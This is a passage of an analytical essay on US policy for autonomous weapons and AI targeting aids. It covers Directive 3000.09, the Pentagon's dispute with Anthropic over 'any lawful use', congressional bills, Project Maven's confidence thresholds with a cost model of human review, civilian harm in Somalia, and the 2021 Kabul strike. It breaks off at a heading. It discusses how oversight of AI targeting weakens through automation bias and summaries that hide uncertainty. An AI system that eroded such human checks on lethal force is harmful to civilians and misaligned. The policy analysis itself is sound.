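The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon must choose its target, but that target can be a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. A general class of target, or a particular model of tank, does not qualify. If the brigade told the swarm to attack any tank in the valley, the swarm would be acting as an autonomous weapon and would normally need senior approval. But the directive gives no rule for deciding when a scattered formation stops being the same group.

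Homing missiles that lock on after launch also count as semi-autonomous. The crew uses tactics to maximize the probability that the missile's seeker will find only the targets they selected. They therefore judge this probability before launch, and may be unable to correct their judgement afterwards.

### Senior review and its exemptions

A new autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice, once before formal development and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff conduct the first review. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

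At the first stage, reviewers must verify that the design follows the operator-input clause and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The second-stage list requires a demonstration that people can exercise appropriate judgement with the weapon, along with realistic testing, a legal review, and arrangements to detect changes that could cause failures. It does not repeat the operator-input clause. A weapon also needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially.

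The Department of Defense exempts four groups of weapons from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed craft, a group the 2012 version did not include;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical means, such as some forms of electronic attack, against equipment.

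In the two defensive groups, the targets must be "materiel", or equipment. The 2012 version was more explicit and ruled out selecting humans as targets.

Patriot's automatic mode appears to fit the second group. The speed of ballistic missiles is a good reason for the exemption. But an aircraft presumably counts as equipment even with a crew aboard, so the exemption covers the kind of weapon that killed three allied and American airmen in 2003. Exempt weapons must still meet the operator-input clause and the testing rules, and the department requires a written record of the decision that a weapon is exempt.

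The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 directive excluded the legal review from this waiver. The 2023 version has no such exception, although a separate paragraph still requires the services to carry out legal reviews.

Human Rights Watch (2023) called for transparent reviews and limited use of waivers. It also noted that the revision had removed the word "human" before "operator" in the definition of an autonomous weapon. The deletion changes little, since the glossary defines an operator as a person. The request for transparency is more important, because outsiders cannot know how often officials have rejected a weapon unless the department publishes the results of its reviews.

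Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, which reviewed the directive with Human Rights Watch, argued that it could make autonomous weapons easier to develop instead of controlling their development. The argument has some merit, because a known route to approval helps a programme manager to plan. But the same weapons would have faced fewer checks without the directive, so the objection is really to the lack of a US ban.

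### Software that only nominates targets

The directive already excluded unarmed drones, and in 2023 the Department of Defense added an explicit exclusion for autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Software that finds and ranks targets for people to consider therefore falls largely outside the directive.

In the example of the covered vehicle beside the warehouse, the directive does not cover the drone that films the vehicle, if the drone is unarmed, or the software at headquarters that marks the vehicle as a probable launcher. It does cover the guided missile that a crew later fires, but the missile is semi-autonomous and an operator has selected its target, so the requirement for a human choice is met. The doubt about the vehicle arose earlier, at the software stage, where the operator-input clause did not apply.

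The exclusion is partial. The glossary lists identifying targets, cueing them to operators and prioritizing selected targets among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon, so the directive would cover similar software built into an armed drone. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, are broader and call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" from personnel, but they do not specify when a program should stop and ask a human.

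One defense of the boundary is that software without a weapon cannot attack anyone, and that the law of war already governs the person who decides. This defense relies on that person reaching an independent view, so it is weaker if software has also supplied most of the target folder.

In June 2026 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, announced "an interoperable network of AI agents" to give commanders better information faster. He said the network would keep human judgement at the centre of every targeting decision, NDTV reported, but the directive has no test for whether it does.

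### The dispute with Anthropic and the order to rewrite the directive

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. The order implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

The term "lawful" permits a wide range of autonomous weapons. The senior review and the operator-input clause are department policy, so the department could relax them without making the resulting weapons unlawful under any statute. A vendor that accepted the new terms would have to rely on the law of war and on policies that could change after it signed.

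Anthropic, which makes the Claude models that the military also used in its Maven targeting software, did not accept. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that the company wanted contractual assurances against use in fully autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans. Hegseth replied that the company must allow any use the Pentagon deemed lawful.

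In February and March, Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed these safeguards, and the government took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive action. President Trump tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude. Hegseth sought to label the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant to protect national security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued.

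The Pentagon has a reasonable point that these decisions should rest with commanders, who answer to elected officials, rather than with a supplier, which does not. A contract is also a poor place for a general rule on the use of force, because it covers only one company's models and a competitor may agree to other terms. But the assurances Anthropic wanted would have survived a change to the directive, while a promise of lawful use might not have restrained the department at all. Neither side's position would have had much effect on target nomination, because a weapon is not fully autonomous if Claude recommends the target and an officer approves the strike.

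On 5 June Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. The update must ensure that the military adopts AI deliberately, in systems that "respect the chain of command", and must follow the memorandum's general AI policy.

Part of that policy responds to the kind of dispute the Pentagon had with Anthropic. The government must make sure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the policy, though agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year.

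The White House did not tell the Pentagon to keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" or the operator-input clause. The policy calls for AI systems that are "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and to "take corrective action as needed". A human on the loop would satisfy this definition, and perhaps so would someone who corrected the system only after a bad strike. A law firm summary on Mondaq, *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, warned that the rewrite could radically change the American approach. That is possible, but the memorandum is brief enough on the subject to allow a modest update too.

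The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. As of early December, no rewritten directive appears to be public, so the 2023 text is still the latest public wording on operator input. The Pentagon may have finished a new version without publicising it, as it did with the targeting doctrine it revised in April. The memorandum also called for a classified annex on sensitive issues, so some of the policy may stay secret.

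The Pentagon has not waited for a public rule to work on the weapons themselves. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, under a four-star officer, to build and supply autonomous systems across the armed forces, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Vincent (2026) reported in December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that officials had deadlines for setting it up.

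### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have tried to write parts of the policy into law so that a Defense Secretary could not change them. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the HALO Act on 8 June, three days after Trump signed the memorandum. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026) uses much of the directive's wording but makes the operator-input clause stricter.

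Under the directive, a weapon that cannot stay within its limits may continue as soon as its operator responds. Under Schiff's bill, it would have to stop, and both an operator and a commander would have to evaluate the problem, assess what was deficient, and recommend changes before preparing to engage again. This review would be more like an accident inquiry than a quick check, and in practice it would probably end most of the engagements it applied to.

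The bill would also require a "designated commander" to review certain steps in advance, such as attacking targets that nobody had authorised or expanding the search area. It would require the same review for actions likely to cause an unintended engagement. This last requirement has the same weakness as the directive, because a weapon has to detect that it may be making a mistake before it can refer the decision to a person.

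The designated commander is the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. In a large operation, this might be a general far from the fighting. The bill makes this officer accountable for "each engagement or class of engagements". The officer could be accountable for a whole class of attacks without approving any particular one, so even this bill does not clearly require a human in the loop.

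The bill's provisions on information are better. They would give operators prompt feedback on the quality and sufficiency of the data a weapon relies on, a requirement the directive does not spell out. The department would have to record targeting data, decision logic and operators' actions in enough detail for a later review. The bill would also restore a rule on lost communications that the department dropped in 2023. It covers weapons that use AI to recommend targets as well as to attack them, but its definition is still based on a weapon system, so it might not cover separate software at a headquarters.

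The annual defence authorization bill is a more likely route into law. Liang reports that the House Armed Services Committee approved its version on 5 June and that the Senate committee finished its own on 10 June. The Senate draft mostly follows a proposal by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted. It also includes much of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, who wanted to require "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), Kelly's provision codifies the 2023 policy.

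Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes the Senate draft as barring lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The draft would give this phrase legal force without defining it. The phrase "ultimate human responsibility" is hardly more exact, since a commander can be responsible for an attack that he never reviewed.

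The draft's specific requirements are more useful. Operators would need to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The Pentagon would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The central record could supply some of the information missing from the public account of Patriot. Much would depend on the Pentagon's testing office, which would have to check that the weapons work as expected. The department has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

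The senators' draft would allow autonomous weapons and require the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, but it would forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. The shorter House version would require the Pentagon to update its own directive and take account of many of the same issues, but would leave most of the wording to the department.

As of July 2026, both versions had cleared their committees but neither had become law. Liang said it was uncertain whether the Senate provisions would pass the full Congress. Congress may have acted since.

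Later that month, two Democrats and a Republican in the House introduced a separate bill on the use of lethal force. Its central requirement, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), is that any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon be subject to "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". The word "or" weakens the requirement considerably, because someone watching a screen could provide oversight without approving anything.

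The same bill would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. This proposal would do the most to improve the review of uncertain intelligence. It would cover decision-support software, which the directive largely leaves out, and give the reviewer information that did not come from the AI.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would require a joint resolution of Congress before the department could field or use fully autonomous weapons, according to the University of Georgia's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI — sort of*. This would limit which weapons the military has, but Congress could not review individual targets.

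### Flexible wording or a fixed approval requirement

Supporters of flexible wording point out that some weapons leave much less time for a decision than others. A Patriot crew may have seconds to stop a ballistic missile, while the operators of a drone circling a town may have hours. If the law required a person to approve every attack, missile defence would need an exemption, and lawyers would argue about its scope. The directive avoids some of this difficulty by requiring a level of human judgment appropriate to each weapon.

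They can also argue that requiring human approval does little good unless the review is effective, which is hard to ensure. The Vincennes had a human in the loop and still shot down the airliner. Careful limits on where and when a weapon may operate could protect more civilians than a rushed decision by a tired operator.

According to the targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April, the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", as quoted by NDTV. Some commanders are more cautious. AP reported that Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference he could see a future in which AI determines what to hit, but said people would first need confidence that it would deliver violence only where they intended.

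The case for a fixed requirement is that somebody can check whether the military has met it. A log can record whether a person approved an attack, but there is no agreed way to show that the level of human judgement was appropriate. The department chooses the standard, applies it to its own weapons and can waive the review. The revised targeting doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI, according to NDTV, but does not provide any.

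A fixed rule would also make it clearer who is accountable. Small Wars Journal quotes Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, on the risk that autonomous systems cause civilian casualties "without any clear human decision-maker in the chain". Better accuracy would not answer the moral objection from Representative Sara Jacobs and her co-sponsors, who argue that no machine should have the power to decide by itself to kill a human being (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons*, 2026).

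Much of this disagreement comes from treating all weapons alike. The need for speed is a strong argument against requiring approval for missile defence, but a weak one for an attack that staff have planned for days. A law could require approval for attacks that are likely to kill people, with a narrow exception for defence against incoming weapons, much as the directive already treats defensive systems separately for senior review. Commanders would lose some fleeting targets, particularly where an enemy can jam their communications, and Congress would have to decide whether that loss was acceptable.

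Such a law would not solve the problem of the covered vehicle. An officer already has to approve that strike, but struggles to find out whether the vehicle is a launcher or a van. The House bill's check against a non-AI source would help if one exists. Such sources will become harder to find as software processes more of the images, intercepts and reports that analysts use, and the officer would learn very little from a second program working from the same photograph.

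## Project Maven's confidence setting and the case for overcollection

The Pentagon's directive largely does not cover software that only recommends targets, so it does not settle how high a confidence score a possible target needs before the software shows it to someone. The best-known American example of such software is Maven, a decision-support system that began in 2017 as a tool for searching drone video. In May 2018 Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, the project's deputy chief, described a control he called a "slide rule" of confidence. According to the trade publication C4ISRNET, he said some operators might want only detections the software scored at 80 per cent or higher. Others might accept scores as low as 20 per cent, because that could bring up things a person wouldn't normally see.

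A lower threshold means fewer misses but more false alarms, so the case for it depends on the person who reviews the extra flags. If that person rejects nearly all the false alarms, the lower threshold only adds review time, but otherwise some false alarms become approved targets.

### From drone video to Maven Smart System

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017, and Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, ran it day to day. Google supplied some of the early technology but decided in 2018 not to renew its contract, after employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, then built the user interface. Much of what outsiders know comes from *Project Maven* (2026), a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, who spoke to Cukor every Friday for a year. The project has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years, according to Lawfare.

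The early software used computer vision, which learns to recognise objects from images that people have labelled. It reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia, in December 2017 and worked badly. Manson told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that the algorithm assessed each frame of video separately. It might detect an object in one frame and lose it in the next, so the marks on the screen flickered. It was also "picking up everything", and the analysts soon stopped using it.

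The project then sent someone who knew how to analyse drone video. This person worked alongside the analysts and encouraged them to try again. They had to settle details such as whether to mark a person with a box or a blob, since a blob could hide a weapon on someone's shoulder. Opinion began to change when the algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen. Floyd said in 2018 that the software had, a couple of times, picked up things the human eye missed.

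These finds are the best evidence for a low threshold, but neither account gives the detection's score or says how many false alarms analysts reviewed in the meantime. Manson says the software was still "extremely shonky for years after that".

"Maven" now refers to a family of programmes. The most widely used is Maven Smart System, which Palantir built. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works. Computer vision puts a yellow box around a possible target on a map or video feed. The user can select the box, see which weapons are nearby, compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said staff used to need eight or nine separate systems for this.

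Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. The system reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates about 80,000 in 2026, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary ordered that the system become a programme of record, which gives it a formal place in the Pentagon's budget. By September Stanley was describing further uses in logistics, force readiness and budgeting, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*.

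Users can also query large language models. So far these have been Anthropic's Claude, though the company's dispute with the Pentagon makes Claude's future there uncertain. The models can search documents, answer in ordinary language and propose courses of action. A former chief technology officer for Maven told Manson that they can also process thousands of computer-vision detections and find patterns over time. In an example Palantir published in March 2026, an AI agent used drone detections fed into the system to recommend next steps.

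Language-model summaries could help a reviewer find one old report among thousands, but they can also hide the doubt that a confidence score shows. Suppose a model writes that launchers have visited a warehouse three times since Monday. It may be summarising three yellow detection boxes that scored 25 per cent each, and an officer who reads only the sentence would not see those scores or be able to question them.

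### What the confidence score means

Detections scored at 80 per cent may be correct more or less often than four times in five, because the score comes from the model's training. It can be relied on to match the real frequency only if somebody has compared the two in similar conditions. Floyd acknowledged that a model trained in one region might make "a few silly mistakes at first" in another.

His team dealt with errors by retraining the model quickly. If the software labelled a palm tree as a person, an analyst could press a button marked "train AI" to save the video frames before and after the mistake. Other staff, some of them airmen waiting for security clearances, relabelled the images, and developers used them to improve the model. At Africa Command, where the project deployed its first algorithm, staff retrained it six times in five days.

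Retraining can make a model more accurate, but it may also change what its confidence scores mean. If it did, analysts would have had to relearn how far to trust a score of 80 several times in one week.

The button is also better at correcting false alarms than misses. Analysts can report only the errors they notice, and with the threshold at 80 they don't see the weaker detections. Developers would therefore learn much more about false alarms, such as palm trees, than about real targets that scored 40. This is a sound reason to use a low setting some of the time, on recorded video, where a false alarm cannot lead to an attack.

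### Overcollecting data and overflagging candidates

"Overcollect rather than undercollect" describes a practice that no official document appears to state as a rule. The phrase covers both extra data and extra flags. Extra data mostly sits in storage, where someone may later search it to settle a doubt, while an extra flag takes up a reviewer's time that day and may lead to a strike.

US Army doctrine on planning collection recommends some redundancy, such as sending several sensors of one type to an important area in case one fails. It also recommends mixing types, so that one sensor can confirm another. But commanders have to rank their requests, so the doctrine supports duplicate coverage of the most important questions rather than collecting everything.

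Forces have collected far more data than they could review. Cook, a colonel in the Royal Canadian Air Force, reports in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence in ISR Operations* (2021) that the Pentagon increased its spending on intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) systems sixfold between 2001 and 2012. In 2008 an American advisory board acknowledged that analysts never reviewed much of the data, and in 2014 the RAND Corporation estimated that they had access to as little as 5 per cent of it. Cook concludes that commanders were having fewer of their intelligence needs met despite the extra collection.

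Officials often cite very large numbers to argue that there is too much video for people to watch. A director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images, said it would need eight million more analysts for the video it expected over 20 years. C4ISRNET reported in 2018 that a year of Central Command's video would fill 325,000 feature films, which is a more manageable amount than it sounds. At two hours a film, that is 650,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for about 325 people, and the US military could presumably assign that many if it thought all the footage was worth watching.

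Unwatched footage is still a good reason to search with software, but a weaker reason to set a low threshold. The footage went unwatched because there were too few analysts, and a low threshold takes up more of their time.

The fear of missing something also depends on the job. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, as head of NGA, worried most about threats that he or his analysts might miss, according to Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats* (2025). He was speaking about warning, and his agency wanted Maven to spot "anomalies" as well as known objects. A low confidence threshold makes sense for warning because a false alarm may waste a few days of analysis, while a missed threat could leave a country unprepared for an invasion.

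The same setting is more dangerous in targeting, where a false alarm can get a van driver killed. Maven Smart System brings the two jobs closer together. Manson says Cukor fought to bypass the intelligence organisations and deliver AI straight to operations. An uncertain detection that once went to an intelligence analyst can now appear in a program that also offers a choice of weapons.

### A rule for when to ask a person

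A simple model shows when software should defer to a person. Let p be the chance that a flagged object is a valid target. Let R, M and W be the losses from a review, a missed target and a wrongful strike, all in the same units. Assume for now that the reviewer is always right.

If the software drops the case, the expected loss is pM, because the target is real with probability p. If someone attacks without a review, the expected loss is (1 − p)W. With a review, the loss is R whether or not the target is real, because a perfect reviewer makes no mistakes.

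Review is cheaper than dropping the case when R is less than pM, and cheaper than attacking when R is less than (1 − p)W. Rearranging these gives the rule:

- drop the case if p is below R/M;
- ask a person if p is between R/M and 1 − R/W;
- act without asking if p is above 1 − R/W.

With invented costs of R = 1, M = 20 and W = 1,000, a person should review anything with between a 5% and a 99.9% chance of being a real target. The upper limit has no use in a decision-support system, because a person approves every attack anyway. It matters for an autonomous weapon, but under the legal presumption of civilian status, a commander may not treat a civilian's death as just another cost to balance.

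On these figures, even Floyd's 20 per cent setting is too strict. If the scores were accurate, it would hide the cases between 5 and 20 per cent, which are worth reviewing. A busier unit should hide more cases, because reviewing one leaves less time for the others. If R rises to 5, for instance, the lower limit rises to 25 per cent.

The lower limit does not depend on W, because a perfect reviewer prevents a wrongful strike however terrible it would be. A doubtful flag therefore only takes up the reviewer's time. This is the reasoning behind overflagging, and it fails if reviewers make mistakes.

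### When the reviewer makes mistakes

Suppose that reviewers approve 95 per cent of real targets and 10 per cent of false alarms. These rates are also invented, but a later section gives measured rates from experiments. The expected cost of a review is now R + 0.05pM + 0.1(1 − p)W, because reviewers reject some real targets and approve some false alarms. With the same costs as before, review is better than dropping the case only when p is above about 0.85.

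The lower limit has moved from 5 per cent to 85 per cent without any change in the software. If a target had a 20 per cent chance of being valid, review would be worthwhile only if the reviewer approved fewer than about one in 285 false alarms.

The 85 per cent figure is sensitive to the other assumptions. If a miss is as harmful as a wrongful strike, as it may be when a missile is heading for a ship, the limit falls to about 10 per cent. If approval only starts a longer process, and later vetting and validation catch nine in ten of the mistakes, the limit falls to about 38 per cent, ignoring the resources those checks use. But they will catch that many only if they use information that the first reviewer did not have.

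A second invented example shows the effect on a day's work. The software examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are targets. A strict setting finds 60 per cent of the targets and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the other objects. A loose setting finds 95 per cent of the targets and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other objects. One analyst, with the same error rates as above, has an hour to review the results.

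| | Strict setting | Loose setting |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets flagged | 60 | 95 |
| False alarms flagged | about 50 | 990 |
| Total flags | about 110 | 1,085 |
| Time for each flag | 33 seconds | 3.3 seconds |
| Real targets approved | 57 | about 90 |
| False alarms approved | about 5 | 99 |
| Share of approvals that are wrong | about 8% | about 52% |

The loose setting gains 33 real targets but adds 94 mistakes. The analyst rejects nine out of ten false alarms, but non-targets outnumber targets by 99 to one, so many mistakes still get through. The example also favours the loose setting by assuming that people judge as well in 3.3 seconds as in 33. To bring the share of mistaken approvals back to 8 per cent, the analyst would have to approve fewer than one false alarm in 100, with a tenth of the time for each alert.

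Hiring more analysts would solve only part of the problem. Ten analysts would restore the 33 seconds, but if their error rates stayed the same, 52 per cent of their approvals would still be wrong. A threshold that is strict enough for one campaign may also be far too low for the next. If the same software were used in a district with only ten targets among the 10,000 objects, about 47 per cent of approvals would be wrong even on the strict setting.

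Supporters of a loose setting can answer that analysts could use its flags to decide where to point another sensor, such as the radar used to search for the covered vehicle, before anyone is asked to approve a target. A second, independent check with the same error rates would cut the share of wrong approvals from 52 to about 10 per cent. This is a good answer where the sensors are available, but the check would require nearly 190 more searches. Overflagging makes most sense for a force with plenty of spare collection capacity, but many commanders have to wait for sensor time.

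### Measured accuracy and speed

Very little public evidence shows how accurate Maven is. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) relays figures for the first generation of models from Manson's book, by way of an article in The Intercept. Detection accuracy was below 30 per cent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10. It is unclear from this secondhand account whether "accuracy" means the share of targets that the models found or the share of flags that were right. This matters for setting the confidence threshold, which may need to be lower if the models find too few targets but needs to be higher if too many flags are wrong.

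The figures are also old, and the models have almost certainly improved, but no comparable figure for the current system appears to be public. Even a good model can still fail in poor conditions. When the Pentagon tried to put Maven's algorithms on small uncrewed boats, ocean spray on the lens could sometimes stop the software from tracking a ship, according to Manson.

Supporters have much more evidence about speed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven Smart System to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) cites the result to show how much the system can speed up targeting. The result is impressive, but it measures output. CSIS claims that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment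 quality", but gives no error rates to support this.

GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), which summarises an interview with Manson, puts Maven's capacity at around 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them. CSIS cites an anonymous NGA official in Manson's book who said that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Both accounts give a fivefold increase, but the first is in daily targets and the second is in speed. To "process" a target could also mean anything from drawing a box around it to completing its folder.

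Manson gave no figure for daily capacity when she spoke to Hendrix. She cited Central Command's claim to have hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, and added that AI was not necessarily the reason. The 5,000 figure should not be read as a count of strikes or of confirmed targets.

Even so, it gives some idea of the burden on reviewers. If 20 people divided 5,000 targets among themselves over a 12-hour shift, each would have just under three minutes per target. The real number of reviewers is not public and may be much larger. Manson describes an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the software had flagged each target. That is one person's experience, and the software may have been right every time, but he had little basis for judging whether it was.

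Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Manson agrees that commanders still do. But from her reporting in 2023 and 2024, she counts six points in the decision cycle where a person used to be involved. Computers were replacing people at three of them, and at another the person was shifting to a supervisory role. Fewer people may therefore have examined a case before the commander makes the final decision.

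Cukor would say that Maven's main benefit is the time it saves. He recalled that before such software, staff spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If Maven saves even part of the time spent gathering data, staff could check each target more carefully and still work faster than before. Whether they do depends on what commanders ask for, and so far the military has mostly advertised how many more targets it can handle.

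Manson argues that outsiders could judge this only if the military disclosed how long it takes to make each decision and how many sources it uses to check each target. The records may well exist, since people have told her that the software tags every piece of data, so investigators could trace how a detection became a strike.

### Civilian harm in Somalia

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) is the first published attempt to compare civilian harm before and after Maven arrived in a conflict. Shabibi produced the analysis with The Intercept, and Airwars, which monitors civilian harm from military action, published it in November 2026. It covers alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years on either side of December 2017, the date Manson gives for Maven's arrival.

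Bot Mutiny reports that Airwars recorded 64 strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the first period, then 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the second. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from roughly one in seven to more than one in five.

Most of the increase in deaths came with the increase in strikes. If strikes had killed civilians at the earlier rate, there would have been about 60 deaths in the second period, so the larger number of strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a higher rate of harm, but that increase is less certain. One in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine strikes, so chance could explain much of the difference between the two rates.

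The increase in strikes began before Maven arrived, though, as Shabibi notes, it is consistent with the software's purpose of finding more targets faster. In early 2017 President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Amnesty International counted 34 US strikes in the rest of that year, more than in the previous five years combined. The declaration loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes and relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm from each.

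The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders cannot compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't. The analysis therefore cannot show that Maven caused the rise. It is evidence against the claim that AI made targeting safer, because an improvement large enough to outweigh the other changes should have appeared in the figures. A smaller improvement might not have appeared.

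The counts are open to dispute. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) reports that Airwars put the number of civilians killed since 2007 at between 71 and 139, while Africa Command, which runs US operations in Somalia, acknowledged two. The new minimum for just four of those years is 104, so Airwars must have added cases or changed how it counts them.

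The Intercept's article includes no response from the Pentagon. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to deterring wars and to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but Bot Mutiny's account mentions no supporting data. Africa Command has disputed similar findings before. When Amnesty reported civilian deaths in Somalia in 2019, an official called its conclusions "incorrect", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*.

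Manson says the project chose Somalia for a trial partly because a failure there would cause less trouble. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told her it was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars. In the model above, W was lower for the project in Somalia than it would have been in Iraq or Afghanistan, although the harm to the people under the drones was the same.

Shabibi also describes a strike in Syria that is more informative about human review than the totals are. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was on the compound. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving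 home from work at an olive press. The friends died and he lost an arm.

The US military rejected Barakat's claim and has not released the results of a second review. If his account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle on the road, the kind of find Floyd had cited as a reason to lower the threshold. Someone still had to work out who was inside, and the military has not published what the commander knew about the occupants before the helicopters fired.

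## The Kabul drone strike of August 2021

On 29 August 2021 an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard in Kabul. It killed Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker who had been driving the car, and nine members of his family. Seven of the dead were children, and the youngest was two, according to the Center for Civilians in Conflict's *Responding to Kabul Strike Investigation, CIVIC Calls for Overdue Changes*. American analysts had watched the car for eight hours and believed it was carrying a bomb meant for Kabul airport.

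No public account of the strike reports that software recommended the target. People chose the car, reviewed the evidence and decided to fire. They had most of a day to do this, while the Patriot crews had about a minute. The case therefore gives some idea of how human review can fail even when reviewers receive no advice from a machine.

### A warning about a white car

Three days before the strike, a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans at the airport, where US forces were running an evacuation. In a briefing published by U.S. Central Command (2021), General Kenneth McKenzie, then its head, said his forces had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats in the 36 hours before the strike, mostly from intercepted signals. Some of it conflicted. One of the most frequent details was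 that the attackers would use a white Corolla.

Corollas are very common in Kabul, so the description fitted many innocent drivers. The strike cell, a Central Command team in Qatar, also had intelligence linking one compound to ISIS-K planners, and it sent as many as six Reaper drones to watch the compound. A white Corolla arrived there at 8:52 a.m.

### Eight hours of errands

Two men got out, met a third and took a bag from him. Ahmadi worked for Nutrition and Education International, a California charity, and one of his errands that day was to collect a laptop. But the airport bomber had used a computer bag. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general who investigated the strike, said the exchange "wasn't lost on people", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

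The car picked up another man with a bag at 9:05 and reached the charity's office half an hour later. At 11:19 three men unloaded bags and jugs there, then drove off. At about the same time the cell received a message that an ISIS-K leader in Kabul was dropping off supplies. It matched what the analysts had just seen, but it would also have matched deliveries all over the city.

After a stop at another office building, the car returned to the charity at 2:00. Analysts then watched several men load the boot with what they took to be explosives. The New York Times found camera footage of Ahmadi filling plastic containers from a hose at around 2:30. He was taking water home from work because deliveries in his neighbourhood had stopped when the Afghan government collapsed (Common Dreams, 2021, citing the Times investigation).

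Four men left in the car at 3:47, and Ahmadi dropped off his passengers one at a time. The drop-offs were consistent with a bomber sending his companions away before an attack, but also with any driver giving colleagues a lift home.

At 4:51 Ahmadi backed the car into the courtyard of his home, about three kilometres from the airport and closer to it than he had been all day. A man walked up to the car, and analysts judged him to be a co-conspirator. The strike cell commander, who had the authority to engage, decided to fire while the car was stationary, partly to reduce the risk to civilians. The missile hit at 4:53.

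The Times reported that the drone operator had scanned the courtyard quickly and seen only one adult man. Said found that the video showed a child there two minutes before the launch. "They 100% did not pick up on the child," he said, according to CBS News.

### The official account and the later records

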